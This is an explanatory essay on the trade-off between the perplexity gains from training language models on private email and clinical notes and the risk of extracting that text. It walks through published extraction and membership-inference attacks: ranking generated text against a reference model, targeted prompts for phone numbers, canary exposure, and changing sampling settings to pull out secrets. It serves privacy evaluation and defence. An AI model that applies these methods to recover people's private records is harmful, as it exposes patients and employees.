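# Private Data in Language Models: Perplexity Gains and Extraction Risk

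## How private text improves prediction, and what perplexity measures

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Most models learn to do this from public writing such as websites, books and code. They predict less well when the text is unlike anything in that material, as a company's emails or a clinic's patient notes often are, because these are full of in-house abbreviations, stock phrases and names. The owner of such an archive can therefore improve a model by training it on the archive, but people who use the model may then be able to extract the private text.

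*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) describes this choice for the provider of an email-writing aid like Google's Smart Compose, who wants good suggestions but does not want the aid to reveal names and addresses from the mail it was trained on. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a financial institution that opens its model to the public through an API, which lets outsiders send in text and get predictions back. The paper excludes someone who builds an autocompleter from their own mail for their own use, since nobody else can query it. The dilemma therefore arises only when some people may read the archive and others may only use the model.

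Medical models show both the possible benefits and the risks of training on private text. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. Such notes record how doctors treat people and how illnesses progress over years, which general text mostly does not, and that knowledge could help with clinical coding, summaries and decision support. But when prompted with a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice, the model repeated training text word for word in 95.9% of its outputs.

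A provider has to measure the gain, usually with perplexity, before deciding whether it is worth such a risk.

### From tokens to perplexity

Before the model runs, a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. To score the model on an existing text, an evaluator uses only the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is zero for a token predicted with certainty and large for an unlikely one. Loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

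Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the formula that Lukas and colleagues use is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all n positions.

Suppose an email contains the words "Send it to Dana", and each word is one token. The table gives invented probabilities for a public model and for the same model after further training on the company's email.

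| Token | Public model | Loss | After private training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 1/8 | 2.08 nats (3 bits) | 1/8 | 2.08 nats (3 bits) |
| it | 1/4 | 1.39 nats (2 bits) | 1/4 | 1.39 nats (2 bits) |
| to | 1/2 | 0.69 nats (1 bit) | 1/2 | 0.69 nats (1 bit) |
| Dana | 1/64 | 4.16 nats (6 bits) | 1/4 | 1.39 nats (2 bits) |
| Average | | 2.08 nats (3 bits) | | 1.39 nats (2 bits) |
| Perplexity | | 8 | | 4 |

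For the public model, the four losses add up to 8.32 nats, the average is 2.08, and exp(2.08) is 8. Multiplying the four probabilities (1/4096), taking the fourth root (1/8) and then the reciprocal gives the same answer. A perplexity of 8 means the model did as well as one that spread its probability evenly over eight tokens at every step. Training on the private text lowers the perplexity to 4.

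All of that improvement came from one name. If training had instead made each of the four tokens twice as probable, the perplexity would also have been 4. A gain on one name could come from learning who works at the company, and a gain spread across all four tokens could come from learning how its employees write. Perplexity is an average, so it does not distinguish the two, though the difference matters a good deal for privacy.

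### Why the ratio counts and the difference does not

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on the Enron corpus, a collection of about 500,000 emails from Enron Corporation employees. Fine-tuning the model (training it further) on these emails lowered its perplexity on Enron emails from 30.28 to 20.63.

It is tempting to call this a gain of 9.65 points, but the points have no fixed value. Because perplexity is an exponential, the saving in loss depends on the ratio of the two figures:

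ln(30.28 / 20.63) = ln(1.468) = 0.38 nats, or 0.55 bits, per token.

A 9.65-point drop in perplexity would lower the loss by only 0.10 nats per token from a starting perplexity of 100, but by 1.63 from a starting perplexity of 12. A model that starts at 8 can't drop that far, because perplexity is never below 1.

The ratio also means that, after fine-tuning, the true next token was on average 1.47 times as probable as before (a geometric average, which suits quantities that multiply). These factors compound, so at the average rate an email of 100 tokens becomes about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as probable. A compression program built on the model could store that email in 55 fewer bits, or roughly seven bytes. The same gain can therefore look large or small depending on how it is described. Percentages have this problem too, since the Enron result is a 32% cut in perplexity but an 11% cut in loss, from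 3.41 nats to 3.03. Nats or bits per token are safer for comparing gains.

Perplexities are also comparable only if the models split the text into the same tokens. The tokenizer directly affects perplexity, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns. If two models each have a total loss of 12 nats on a sentence, they predict it equally well. But a model that splits the sentence into four tokens averages 3 nats per token, for a perplexity of 20, while one that splits it into six averages 2 nats, for a perplexity of 7.4. The Enron comparison avoids this problem because both sides use the same GPT-2 base model.

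### Why the test text must stay out of training

Utility here means perplexity on held-out text, such as emails or notes from the same source as the training data that the developers kept out of training. Huang and colleagues define the provider's goal as achieving low perplexity on a held-out part of the private data while disclosing as little as possible.

Perplexity on the training text is a poor measure of utility because it rewards memorisation. Lukas and colleagues point out that the "optimal" solution to the training objective is to memorise every record. A model that did this perfectly would have a perplexity close to 1 on the email archive it was trained on, but might be useless for predicting new email. It would also be about the worst possible model for privacy, yet its memorisation of private records would be counted as a gain in utility.

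In Ronaghi and colleagues' medical model, training loss fell from 0.192 to 0.112 over three epochs, or full passes through the notes. If those losses are in nats, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of 1.21 and 1.12. Perplexity on held-out notes rose from 1.505 to 1.563, an increase in loss of about 0.04 nats per token. The extra passes made the model slightly worse at predicting new notes, even though its training loss was still falling.

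(These perplexities are far below the Enron ones. Clinical notes repeat themselves heavily, with templates and with passages that doctors copy from one visit's note into the next, though the two models and their tokenizers also differ, so the text cannot take all the credit.)

Copied text can also inflate held-out scores. If an evaluator splits an archive note by note, a paragraph copied from one note to another can end up in both the training and held-out sets, as can a signature repeated across a thousand emails. A model that had memorised the paragraph or the phone number in the signature would then get a better held-out score. Splitting by patient or sender removes much of this overlap, but it also makes the test harder, because the model must predict text involving people it has no data on. A hospital that mostly treats returning patients might reasonably care about the easier test,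 which includes patients already in the training data.

When a system looks up text in a store, the test emails also need to be kept out of that store. Otherwise, the system can find each email and copy the next word from it. The system's settings need to be chosen on text separate from the test set. Huang and colleagues chose theirs on one held-out set and reported perplexity on another.

### Two ways in

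Private text can enter a system through the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. In training, the model predicts each next token of the private text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the true token more probable. After many adjustments, the weights encode patterns in the archive, such as how its writers open a message or order a clinical note, and they may also encode particular strings. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron mail, while Ronaghi and colleagues continued a larger model's original training on about a billion tokens of notes. The provider no longer needs the archive once training ends. However, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, consider it infeasible to remove text from a model after training, and they note that a legal duty to erase data, as under the European Union's General Data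 Protection Regulation, could mean retraining for every request.

The other way is to leave the weights unchanged and put the text in a datastore, which the system searches as the model generates. In a nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, each entry pairs a context from the archive, which an encoder has turned into a vector (a list of numbers), with the token that followed it. At each step the system finds the stored contexts closest to the current one, turns the tokens that followed them into a second set of probabilities, giving closer contexts more weight, and mixes these with the model's own prediction. Suppose the public model gives "Dana" a probability of 0.02, the neighbours give it 0.6, and the neighbours have a weight of one quarter. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.165, and the loss on that token drops from 3.91 nats to 1.80 without any training on the email that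 supplied the name. Other systems retrieve whole passages and place them in the model's prompt. Min and colleagues tried both methods with models trained only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, across 14 kinds of writing that included emails and clinical notes. The kNN-LM did better, and closed 90% of the performance gap to Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text under copyright or under restrictive or unknown licences. That figure is an average over books and news as well as private text, so it is not an estimate for any one hospital. Deletion is much simpler with a datastore than with trained weights, since the provider can remove a single record.

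A provider can also combine the two, because the encoder is normally a language model and can be fine-tuned on the same private text that fills the store. None of this shows which method is safer, because a record that is easy to delete may still be easy to extract while it is in the store.

### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity is useful for this kind of work because it needs no human graders, applies to any text, and shows improvements too small to appear in a test of finished answers. But it measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, and a provider usually wants something else. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, although the two have tracked each other surprisingly well.

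In the "Send it to Dana" example, the model gave "Dana" a probability of 1/4 after private training, and perplexity halved. But if it gave "David" 1/3, an autocompleter that shows only its first choice would still suggest the wrong name, and the person typing would notice no improvement. Conversely, a small rise in probability can make the right word the first choice while barely changing the average.

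Perplexity also weighs every token equally. In a patient's note, a digit in a drug dose counts as much as a comma, and a long run of template text ("Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath") counts more than either. A model can lower its perplexity considerably by predicting the template better. This may save a doctor some typing but does not improve a summary or a diagnosis, so a hospital that wants better summaries should test those directly. A model also gets credit for predicting the author's mistakes, because the target is whatever the author wrote.

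In late 2026, researchers publicly disputed whether perplexity is a good general measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a shared measure between developers and published figures for OpenAI's base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that these figures come from held-out text in OpenAI's own codebase. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw drawbacks in using it to set limits. He also stressed that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and assist people. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows how large that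 omission is with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Much of this dispute concerns comparisons between models that differ in many ways at once. A provider can make a more reliable comparison by training the same model with and without its private text, then scoring both versions on the same held-out emails with the same tokenizer. This measures how much the private text lowers the loss in nats per token, but not how much it will improve the emails its staff write.

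## How extraction risk is counted

Held-out perplexity measures what a provider gains from its private text. To measure extraction risk, an evaluator has to act as an outsider, prompting the model and checking its output against the private text. The result depends heavily on what the outsider already knows, how many tries they get and how closely the output must match to count as a leak, so a leak rate means little without those details.

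### Generating candidates and ranking them

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) introduced a two-step attack that later studies have adapted. They ran it on GPT-2, which was trained on public web pages, so nothing they recovered was secret.

The attacker first generates a lot of text. Carlini and colleagues produced 200,000 samples with each of three methods: no prompt, no prompt but with extra randomness over the first 20 tokens, and a prompt of five to ten tokens taken from a web page. The attacker then picks out the samples that the model copied from its training data. This is a form of membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in the training data.

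Perplexity alone is a poor score for finding memorised text, although a model should predict its own training text well. When the team inspected 100 unprompted samples from among the 1,000 with the lowest perplexity, only 9 contained memorised text. Many of the others were repetitions such as "I love you. I love you", which are easy to predict whether or not they were in the training data.

The remedy is to compare the target model with a reference predictor that has not memorised the same text, ideally a model that never saw the data. Carlini and colleagues suggested such a model but instead used smaller versions of GPT-2, the file compressor zlib, and GPT-2's own perplexity on a lowercased copy of the sample. Suppose a repetitive sample has a perplexity of 1.2 under both the target and the reference model, while a stranger's address has a perplexity of 3 under the target and 200 under the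 reference. Ranking by the target's perplexity alone puts the repetitive sample first. The ratio of the target's log-perplexity to the reference's is 1 for the repetitive sample and 0.21 for the address, so ranking by the lowest ratio puts the address first.

Using zlib as the reference raised the number of hits among 100 unprompted samples from 9 to 59, and with web prompts the number reached 67. Across all combinations of method and score, the team inspected 1,800 candidates and found 604 distinct memorised examples, which OpenAI helped confirm against the training data. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals.

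### What the attacker seeks and already knows

That attack was untargeted, meaning it collected whatever private text the model produced. A targeted attack seeks a particular kind of item, such as a phone number. Huang and colleagues ran both kinds on their Enron models. They assumed the attacker can request completions and perplexities but cannot see the weights.

For the targeted attack, they prompted the models with words that commonly come before phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses. They ranked the outputs by perplexity relative to a reference, kept the top 1,000 and counted the distinct identifiers that also appeared in the private emails. For the untargeted attack, they prompted with snippets of web pages, kept the top 5,000 outputs and compared each with the most similar private email. They counted an output as a good reconstruction if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5.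 ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

The two totals are not comparable, because a phone number has to match exactly, whereas a legal disclaimer that is only partly reproduced can count as a reconstruction. Neither total gives the share of the archive that an attacker could recover.

Definitions also differ in whether they assume the attacker has access to the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a text extractable if someone without that access can construct a prompt that makes the model output it. They call it discoverable if the model outputs it when prompted with the words that preceded it in the training data. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is" is "555-6789", the number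 is discoverable. This example comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), which calls such text "extractable with k tokens of context" rather than discoverable.

The two definitions have produced very different figures. The GPT-2 attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of the training data. In tests that supplied about 50 tokens of true context, many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data. Nasr and colleagues concluded that most of this gap arose because attacks were already producing far more training text than researchers could verify by hand.

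With private archives, I would not lean too hard on the distinction.

 

An outsider may well know the preceding words, because email signatures and clinical templates begin predictably. A relative or former employee could supply many of the details in Ronaghi and colleagues' prompts, such as a patient's date of birth.

The count also depends on how long a match must be. Nasr and colleagues counted only verbatim runs of at least 50 tokens, after finding that, apart from quotations, news articles written after the training data was collected shared no run longer than 25 tokens with that data. This rule excludes accidental matches, but it would also miss a leaked phone number.

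### From perplexity to the chance of a leak

Both definitions give a yes or no, but a model that samples its output can give a different answer on every try. The chance of a leak follows from the same losses that make up perplexity. Take a secret of L tokens, and let P be the model's perplexity on those tokens alone, given the text before them. The average loss is then ln P and the total loss is L · ln P. Since the probability of a string is the exponential of minus its total loss,

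probability of sampling the secret = exp(−L · ln P) = 1 / Pᴸ

If one sample succeeds with probability q, then n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Perplexity on the secret | 10 tokens, one sample | 10 tokens, at least once in 1,000 samples | 50 tokens, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| 2 | 0.1% | 62% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
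| 1.1 | 39% | almost 100% | 0.9% |

The perplexity in this table covers only the secret. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the perplexity of one ten-token secret in a 10,000-token file from 1,000 to 1.1 and changes nothing else. The chance of sampling the secret rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 39%, but the perplexity of the whole file falls by 0.7%. Perplexity on held-out text that lacks the secret would not change. A provider therefore cannot judge extraction risk from the perplexity it uses to measure utility.

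Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, built a definition on this arithmetic. A text is (n, p)-discoverable if, given its true prefix, n samples produce the exact continuation at least once with probability p or more. An evaluator can find q with a single query and then solve for the number of samples:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

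A 90% chance of extracting the ten-token secret with a perplexity of 2 takes 2,357 samples. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion models, multiplying the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where the model samples it.

Most earlier tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. This can miss a leak because of a single token. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the true continuation matched the model's most likely token for 36 tokens and its second most likely for the next. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the true text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens produced the whole 50-token continuation with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

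On 10,000 Enron excerpts from Pythia's training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the excerpts from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while sampling could eventually extract 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. But greedy tests can also overstate what someone with few tries would get. When extraction had to be near-certain (p = 0.999), sampling from the smaller model needed more than 169 tries to approach the greedy rate. The choice of test also changed which model looked safer, since greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, while sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo 1.3B.

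With enough samples, a model might also produce a private text by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked for this by running the same test on spam emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 samples, with p set at 0.9, the rate was 0.3% for the unseen emails and 4.4% for the training emails. This is good evidence that luck explains little of the result. Unseen Enron emails would have been a stricter control, though, because they share signatures and stock phrases with the training emails.

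### Canaries and exposure

Real secrets are hard to use as tests because an evaluator has to find them first and cannot control how often each one appears. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) instead added a made-up secret, called a canary, to a small model's training text: "The random number is 281265017". After training, they computed the model's total loss on all one billion versions of the sentence, one for each possible nine-digit number. The canary had the lowest loss, at 14.63 bits, compared with 18.56 bits for a version with one digit changed.

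Exposure turns the canary's place in that list into a score:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary ranked first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30, one ranked thousandth has about 20, and one in the middle has 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list.

Exposure can reveal memorisation that ordinary output would not. A loss of 14.63 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 25,000, so few users would see this canary. Greedy decoding would not produce it, because the model's most likely first digit was 0. But a more efficient search recovered a nine-digit canary of this kind in about 100,000 queries, whereas trying every number would take a billion. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses similar likelihood comparisons to detect slight increases in likelihood that do not show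 in generated text.

Exposure scores depend on the number of candidates, so they are not directly comparable across types of secret. When the *Secret Sharer* team trained models on individual Enron employees' mail, they extracted a social security number with an exposure of 32 but failed to extract a credit card number with an exposure of 36. The maximum is about 30 for a nine-digit number and 53 for a sixteen-digit one. (A score can exceed the maximum because the team estimated exposure by fitting a curve to a sample of candidates.)

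The team also tested Smart Compose with canaries made of random words. Even a canary planted 10,000 times in a training set of billions of word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for their extraction methods to work. Such a test measures how readily a model trained this way memorises random strings, but not which real secrets it has memorised.

### Counting the tries an attacker needs

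Hayes and colleagues' main tests sampled only from the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step. A secret that contains any lower-ranked token had no chance of being generated, however many samples were drawn. An attacker who can change the sampling settings can remove that limit, so *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proposes a measure meant to hold for any settings.

A model served through an API is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ tries, on average, to extract any stretch of at least l tokens from the protected text. At b = 0 the attacker succeeds on the first try, at b = 10 after about a thousand tries, and at b = 32 after about four billion. The stretch that is easiest to extract determines b, so a single memorised signature can reduce b to zero.

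To estimate b, Liu and colleagues run the protected text through the model once and record where each true token ranks among the possible next tokens. If the true token ranks third, an attacker can restrict the model to its top three tokens and raise the temperature, which evens out their probabilities, until each has a chance of about one third. No combination of these settings does better, because any that allows the true token also allows two others at least as likely. The best chance for a token of rank r is therefore 1/r, and the best chance for a stretch of text is the product of these fractions. Ranks of 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 give one sixth, so b is about 2.6. For tokens ranked below those whose probabilities the API reveals, the estimate uses the model's ordinary probability instead of 1/r.

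Ranks can reveal a risk that the perplexity formula understates. If each token of a ten-token secret has a probability of 0.51, perplexity is just under 2 and ordinary sampling finds the secret about once in 840 tries. But each token ranks first, because it has more than half the probability. Greedy decoding would therefore output the whole secret on the first try, so b is 0.

The estimate is pessimistic because a real attacker would not know the ranks. It may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the true preceding text is the best possible prompt. Liu and colleagues found that prompts optimised with hundreds of times more queries barely beat the original 50-token prefix, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. The definition also applies to an attacker who wants one particular stretch of text. If the attacker would accept any of a million protected stretches, the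 guarantee can weaken by up to 20 bits, from b = 32 to b = 12, or about 4,000 tries.

Liu and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Enron emails. Training emails were easier to extract than held-out ones, but the gap was generally small, and it grew with the length of the passage. The easiest texts to extract included form emails, boilerplate, and unusual passages with few plausible continuations after the prefix. Some held-out emails were also easy to extract, so a low b shows that a model can readily output a text but doesn't show that the model memorised it.

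They also measured how much fixed settings miss, using the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B on web text. When the model could choose only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the share of 50-token stretches they could extract levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 tries.

### Why an attack count is a lower bound

An attack finds only the leaks that its prompts, sample size and ranking allow. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 GPT-2 samples but inspected only 1,800, so their 604 examples are a minimum even for the text they generated. Huang and colleagues' targeted count excludes any phone number outside the top 1,000 outputs. A count of zero means only that one attack failed. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that attacks only improve over time.

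Other privacy tests do not remove this uncertainty. Liu and colleagues show that a model that resists membership inference is not guaranteed to resist extraction. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, reliably limits extraction only when the secret is hard to guess beforehand.

Attack counts are still useful for comparing two versions of a model, provided the evaluator uses the same prompts, number of samples and matching rule for both. Given the reversal between Pythia and GPT-Neo, the comparison is worth repeating with more than one decoding method.

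### Private information without a fixed form

Brown and colleagues make the more basic objection that privacy depends on who shares information with whom, not on particular strings. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob asks about custody of her children and later tells Charlie. A model could reveal the divorce to a stranger without repeating a word of Alice's message, and an exact-match test would record no leak.

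String counts can also include harmless material, such as a phone number that belongs to a company rather than a private person. The person at risk is not always the one who wrote the text. Brown and colleagues found an Enron employee who had emailed their wife's social security number to a colleague. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for public use, which would rule out most uses a company or hospital has in mind.

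Some privacy rules do list specific kinds of identifier. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a US health-privacy law, names 18, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and medical record numbers. A hospital may treat records as de-identified if it removes all of them and knows of no way the remaining information could identify someone. Brown and colleagues themselves accept that removing well-defined items is useful in limited cases. A count of leaked identifiers therefore measures a harm that the law recognises, even if it misses others.

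Of those others, the link between a patient and a diagnosis is probably the most important for a hospital. Brown and colleagues cite an attack on models trained on clinical notes. More than 4% of the generated sentences that contained a patient's name also contained one of that patient's true conditions. Some of those matches could be luck, since many conditions are common, so such a test also needs a comparison with patients whose notes were not in the training data.

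## Four ways of using private email and medical text, compared

To weigh the perplexity gain against the extraction risk, a provider needs both measured on the same models. Huang and colleagues did this for four systems: a public model alone, that model fine-tuned on private text, the public model with the private text in a datastore, and the fine-tuned model with that datastore. They posted a first version of the paper in May 2023 and published the final one that December at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. All four systems use the base version of GPT-2, which was small even then, so a 2026 model is unlikely to produce the same figures. The differences between the systems are more informative, at least where they are large.

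### How a kNN-LM predicts a token

The two systems with a datastore are kNN-LMs, a design from *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019). It is based on the idea that recognising two similar contexts is easier than predicting what follows them. For example, an English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" would be followed by the same words without knowing the title of any of his novels.

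The datastore holds one entry for every token in the archive. To predict a token, the system finds the k stored contexts closest to the current one, which are its neighbours. It gives each neighbour a weight that shrinks exponentially with distance, then scales the weights so they add up to one. A token's neighbour probability is the total weight of the neighbours it followed in the archive. The system mixes this with the language model's probability for that token.

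In symbols, for a possible next token y after a context x:

p_kNN(y | x) = [Σ exp(−dᵢ / t) over neighbours followed by y] / [Σ exp(−dᵢ / t) over all k neighbours]

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

Here dᵢ is the squared distance to neighbour i, and t is a temperature that controls how much more weight closer neighbours get (Huang and colleagues set it to 1). p_LM is the language model's own probability, and λ is the datastore's share of the mixture.

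Suppose a prompt ends partway through a phone number, and the next digit is 4 in all the neighbours. Then p_kNN is 1 for "4" and 0 for everything else. With λ = 0.3, "4" gets a probability of at least 0.30, even if the language model gives it almost none. If the language model gives each of the ten digits 0.1, "4" gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 and every other digit gets 0.07. Another token can beat "4" only if its probability under the language model is higher by more than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which rarely happens when the model is predicting an unfamiliar phone number.

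It matters a great deal that "4" is the most probable digit. If each of ten digits in a row ranked first with probability 0.37, ordinary sampling would produce the whole number about once in 21,000 tries (0.37¹⁰), while greedy decoding would produce it on the first try. Huang and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step, so their attack was well suited to finding such strings.

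A single close match can receive almost all the weight among the neighbours. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, the language model gave "development", the next word in a passage about a New Zealand rugby tour, a probability of 0.124. The search found a training sentence about the same team's captain with nearly the same wording, and that sentence received 0.998 of the weight. At λ = 0.25, the best value they found for Wikipedia text, the mixture gives "development" a probability of about 0.34.

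They found that the datastore helped most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. Names and near-duplicates are also much of what a provider wants to keep private. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that a datastore made GPT-2 worse at predicting low-frequency tokens. But that result concerns single tokens, and a phone number is a rare string made of very common tokens, so the result does not show that phone numbers are safe in a datastore.

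### What went into the comparison

For the email test, Huang and colleagues kept only the body of each Enron message and searched for identifiers with regular expressions, which match fixed patterns of characters. They found 1,621 distinct phone numbers, 1,396 web addresses and 758 email addresses, or 3,775 identifiers in total. Only 1,921 emails contained a phone number, which seems low for an archive of about 500,000. The patterns may have missed some numbers, and the test would not count a leak of those.

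For each datastore system, the team tried values of k from 64 to 2,048 and of λ from 0.1 to 0.5, and kept the pair with the lowest perplexity on a validation set. They did not consider privacy when choosing these settings, so the leak counts come from systems tuned only for prediction.

The targeted attack generated 10,000 outputs from prompts such as "Please call us at" and searched the top 1,000. The untargeted attack generated 100,000 outputs and checked the top 5,000 for reconstructions, defined as outputs with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. Two outputs that reproduce the same email count as two reconstructions.

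For the December version, the team added a second archive of 5,000 medical transcriptions, with 4,500 for training and the rest for evaluation. They ran only the untargeted attack on it. They also replaced the public text, the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103, with patient summaries from published case reports. Without any private records, this change lowered the public model's perplexity on the transcriptions from 31.42 to 23.83, a drop in loss of 0.28 nats per token. The medical gains below are measured from 23.83, so they exclude what the model could learn from public medical writing.

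### The results

In both tables, the nats gained are the logarithm of the public model's perplexity divided by the system's own. The Enron results were:

| System | Perplexity | Nats gained per token | Identifiers extracted | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 30.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 20.63 | 0.38 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with private datastore | 18.41 | 0.50 | 35 | 591 |
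| Fine-tuned model with private datastore | 16.12 | 0.63 | 54 | 656 |

And for the medical transcriptions:

| System | Perplexity | Nats gained per token | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 23.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 12.00 | 0.69 | 769 |
| Public model with private datastore | 9.70 | 0.90 | 122 |
| Fine-tuned model with private datastore | 6.61 | 1.28 | 812 |

Every system that used private text predicted better than the public model and also leaked private text. The system with the best perplexity also had the highest leak counts on both archives. But among the other systems, better prediction did not always come with more leakage. On the medical text, the datastore alone improved perplexity more than fine-tuning did, with about a sixth as many reconstructions.

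The gains from fine-tuning and from the datastore overlap heavily. On Enron, the separate gains sum to 0.88 nats, but the combined system gained only 0.63. Once the datastore is in place, fine-tuning adds 0.13 nats, about a third of what it gains by itself. Presumably both methods pick up much of the same information about how Enron employees write.

The datastore beat fine-tuning on both archives, but this is not a general rule. Khandelwal and colleagues tested a model trained on Wikipedia on a collection of books. Adding a datastore of books lowered its perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, a gain of 0.53 nats. A model trained on the books from the start reached 11.89, a gain of 1.08 nats. However, that was a full training run on about 700 million words of books, which is very different from fine-tuning a finished model on a company's email.

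The highest count of extracted identifiers, 54, is only 1.4% of the 3,775 in the archive. That share is a minimum, since the attack used only 10,000 outputs and a handful of stock phrases. The reconstruction counts, however, could be too high, because medical transcriptions share headings and stock sentences. A model that had learned the format could produce an ultrasound report that overlaps with a real one without copying anything specific to that patient. The public model's count of zero doesn't rule this out, because that model had never seen the format. Comparing the outputs with held-out transcriptions would have shown how many matches arise this way.

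### Leaks per nat gained

Dividing each leak count by the nats gained shows how much leakage came with each unit of better prediction. Huang and colleagues do not report these ratios, which are calculated here from their tables. For example, the fine-tuned model on Enron had 28 leaks and a gain of 0.384 nats, or about 73 leaks per nat.

| System | Enron identifiers per nat | Enron reconstructions per nat | Medical reconstructions per nat |
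|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 73 | 1,620 | 1,120 |
| Public model with private datastore | 70 | 1,190 | 136 |
| Fine-tuned model with private datastore | 86 | 1,040 | 633 |

By this measure, fine-tuning and the datastore are about equal on identifiers, but the datastore does better on reconstructions, by a factor of eight on the medical text.

The ratios are useful only for comparing systems within a column, because they depend on how many outputs the attacker generated and kept, and another attack would give different values. They also treat every leak as equally bad and every nat as equally useful. They are not useful to a hospital that cannot tolerate a single leaked record.

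For a provider that already has one of these systems, the more useful figure is the effect of adding the other. Adding the datastore to the fine-tuned medical model improves perplexity by 0.60 nats and adds 43 reconstructions, or about 72 per nat. Fine-tuning the medical model that already has a datastore improves it by 0.38 nats and adds 690 reconstructions, or about 1,800 per nat. The Enron figures show a smaller difference in the same direction. Adding the datastore second adds about 105 identifiers and 146 reconstructions per nat, while fine-tuning second adds about 143 and 489. On these figures, a hospital with a working datastore would have to value the extra 0.38 nats very highly to justify fine-tuning on its records as well.

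### Does a datastore leak more than fine-tuning?

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues describe kNN-LMs as "more susceptible to leaking private information from their private datastore than parametric models", which have no datastore. In the main text, they write that the risk from the private datastore is greater than the risk from the fine-tuned model.

This claim depends on whether "kNN-LM" means the public model with a datastore or the fine-tuned model with one. Adding a datastore of private text to a model already fine-tuned on that text does seem to increase the leak, although the increase in reconstructions is small. The fine-tuned model leaked 28 identifiers without the datastore and 54 with it, while Enron reconstructions rose from 620 to 656 and medical reconstructions from 769 to 812.

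But a provider choosing between the two methods needs to compare fine-tuning alone with the datastore alone, and for that comparison the claim rests on 35 identifiers against 28. Five of the seven extra identifiers are web addresses and two are email addresses. Both totals include 11 phone numbers. HIPAA lists web addresses as identifiers, but most people would rather a stranger learn a web address than their phone number.

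A gap of seven could also easily be due to chance. The tables have no error bars, and the paper reports no repeated runs. If the leaks were independent random events, the difference between two counts of this size would have a standard deviation of about 8. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because leaks come in clusters. One memorised email signature can yield a phone number, an email address and a web address.

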